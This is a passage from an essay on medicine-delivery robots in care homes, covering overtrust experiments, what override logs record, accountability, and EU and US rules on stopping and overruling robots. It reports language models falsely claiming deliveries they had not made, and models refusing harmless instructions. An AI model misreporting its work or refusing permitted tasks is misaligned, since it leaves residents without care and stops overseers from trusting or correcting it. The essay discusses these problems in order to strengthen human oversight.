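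Following the robot may be reasonable, since a written schedule is often more reliable than memory and an hour's difference may not matter. More explanation from the robot didn't significantly change what people chose, but it did change whom they blamed. When the robot gave no explanation, half of them thought the user had misremembered. When it explained that someone had updated the schedule through a shared family account, only 22% thought so, and 35% suspected that another person had changed the settings. A robot that shows where its information came from may therefore help a resident find the cause of an error, even if she takes the tablet anyway.

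Friendliness could make overtrust worse. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students searched for coded cubes with a robot dog that a hidden researcher controlled. The dog was either good or bad at finding the right cubes. It was also either attentive, following the student and doing a "happy dance" at each success, or aloof. The student and the dog then worked on nine visual puzzles, and the dog gave wrong answers to five.

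Students copied wrong answers from the attentive but incompetent dog about as often as from the competent dogs, but copied fewer from the aloof, incompetent one. The difference was barely statistically significant, but the students' trust ratings showed the same pattern more strongly. One participant trusted the attentive dog "not because it's always right" but because it felt dependable. A care home that buys an attentive robot should therefore expect residents to overlook more of its mistakes.

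None of these experiments tested whether a nurse would overrule a robot's mistaken refusal. Nurses know more about medicines than the participants did, and they may find a robot's refusals irritating enough to challenge. But a busy nurse could assume that the robot had a good reason to withhold a tablet. The home could find out by running drills with a dummy patient, in which the robot sometimes brings the wrong packet and sometimes refuses to bring the right one. Until staff reliably catch both errors, their ability to step in is a poor reason to give the robot weaker checks.

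### What the log has to record

Anyone reviewing a departure from instructions must be able to reconstruct what the robot knew, what it did and who intervened. The entries below continue the account of Mrs Novak's evening.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The instruction, its author and any later changes | Doctor's order for gliclazide with dinner, unchanged since March |
| What the robot detected, from which source and when | Kitchen record: dinner tray returned full. No glucose reading |
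| The rule and software version in use | Tablet rule, version 4 |
| What the robot did, according to its sensors | 20:10: tray stayed locked |
| Whom it told, in what words, and when they opened the message | Nurse: sent 20:10, opened 21:58 |
| What the patient said about it | Nothing recorded |
| Who overruled the robot, with what authority and why | Nurse, 22:05, by badge: "Care worker took her toast at 21:30" |
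| What happened next | 22:12: nurse collected the tablet, found the toast uneaten and did not give it |

The last two rows show why a reviewer needs the outcome as well as the decision. The nurse overruled the robot because of a reasonable belief that turned out to be false, and she found out only because she went to the room. If the log ended at 22:05, it would look as though Mrs Novak had taken gliclazide on an empty stomach.

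The log should take its facts from sensors and software records, not from a language model's summary, because in Kim and colleagues' delivery tests, models reported deliveries they hadn't made. Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish an account of what the machine attempted and observed from a justification, which has to show why another decision wasn't possible. A log can provide the account, but a clinician still has to judge the justification.

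The robot must also log the orders it carries out. If it records only departures, a reviewer can count how often it held back gliclazide after a missed meal, but not how often it wrongly delivered the tablet. The log should also record changes to settings and who made them. In the home robot study, the family shared one account, so people could not tell whether a partner or a child had changed the medicine time.

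Such a log records what Mrs Novak eats, refuses and says, so most staff shouldn't be able to browse it. It also lets managers monitor staff. If managers use it only to find nurses who overruled the robot, nurses will learn to let the robot's wrongful refusals stand, or to carry tablets by hand without recording why. Reviewers should look just as hard for refusals that somebody should have overruled.

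### Who answers for what

Since the robot itself can't be held accountable, responsibility has to fall on people and organisations, and often on several at once.

The maker should be responsible for what it designed and promised. If the robot mistakes a full plate for an eaten dinner, or delivers a tablet after the nurse has cancelled it, the product is at fault unless the care home ignored the instructions for use. The maker should also be responsible for a warning so vague that a careful nurse would misread it.

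The care home chooses the robot's tasks, the rules and the staffing. If it lets the robot carry gliclazide on shifts when no nurse can answer its calls, an unanswered call is mainly the home's failure. The home is also mainly at fault if everyone on the corridor shares a badge, because the log will then show the name of a nurse who may not have been at work.

The nurse remains accountable for delegated tasks and for her own clinical decisions. If the message was clear that Mrs Novak hadn't eaten, and the nurse forced the delivery without checking, she should answer for that, but not for a sensor fault she couldn't have detected. A visitor or care worker who bypasses the access controls is responsible for doing so, though the home may be too if the controls were easy to bypass.

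Slavkovik and colleagues' proposal would require people to formally accept liability each time they overrule the robot. This would make them stop and think, and discourage casual overrides. But it would also penalise nurses for correcting the robot's mistakes, and a worse robot would need correcting more often. If the robot refused as many harmless instructions as the average model in Nakao and Takemoto's test, a nurse would repeatedly have to accept liability just to get her residents what they were supposed to have.

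It would be fairer for the nurse to confirm that she has read the robot's reason for refusing, give her own reason, and bear the same responsibility as if she had given the tablet without a robot. An employer is also usually liable for its employees' negligence at work, so her confirmation would not release the care home from liability.

### What the law and safety standards cover

The main product rules say a great deal about stopping a robot and very little about when it may decline an instruction.

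The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It requires stop controls to take priority over start controls and the emergency stop to work in every operating mode. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine. The stop must halt the danger without creating a new one, so a lifting robot can't cut its power if that would drop the patient. Designers may restrict some functions to certain categories of operator, so a badge could let only nurses force the robot to make a delivery. They must also adapt the machine to limit psychological stress from working with it.

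A robot could approach gently, hand over the wrong tablet and still satisfy all those requirements. The regulation's rules for machines whose behaviour evolves through learning are more relevant to discretion. These machines must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and they must keep data on safety-related decisions for a year. The regulation also requires that a supervisor can receive information remotely from autonomous mobile machinery, according to HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment.

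It isn't clear how far such rules apply to decisions about medicines. The regulation defines a safety function as a function that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Read literally, this covers a check that withholds gliclazide after a missed dinner. A maker might reply that the law concerns dangers from the machine, not from the drug. A buyer should ask which reading the maker used when assessing the robot.

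Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. It doesn't specify which of a robot's refusals should stand, and it gives the power to overrule to the overseer, who may not be the patient. A robot whose AI only chooses between errands may not count as high-risk.

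These duties are also some way off, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, as The National Law Review reports, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

For robots that count as machinery, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* instead requires the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* cautions that the effect of these requirements will depend on wording the Commission has yet to adopt. The articles the Commission must carry over include those on human oversight and automatic logs, but not the one that makes organisations using high-risk AI assign oversight to competent people. A care home should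 therefore put that duty in its own policy.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can't exclude this liability by contract or reduce it because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. If a robot's defect and a nurse's hasty override together harmed Mrs Novak, the override would not reduce what the maker owed her, although the maker might try to recover part of it from the care home.

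The directive also makes logs valuable, because a court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it doesn't. Mrs Novak would normally have three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who was liable. The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is only six months, so a home that deletes them on that schedule could lose the record of who decided what while she can still sue.

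In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates a robot as a medical device if its intended use is medical. A powered patient lift qualifies, while a cart that carries linen normally doesn't. Nursing homes must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused. These rules cover safety and performance but include no general test for when a device may decline a nurse's instruction. State law governs most injury claims.

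ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots first published in 2014, mainly covers physical hazards such as collisions and instability. It also requires makers to reduce the risk from a robot's wrong autonomous decisions, which could include bringing the wrong object. But the 2014 edition excludes robots that are medical devices, and it doesn't rank the people who give instructions. Even if a robot is certified as compliant, the care home still has to decide whether the nurse's "Give it" should override the robot's uncertainty, and have the maker set the robot's permissions to match.
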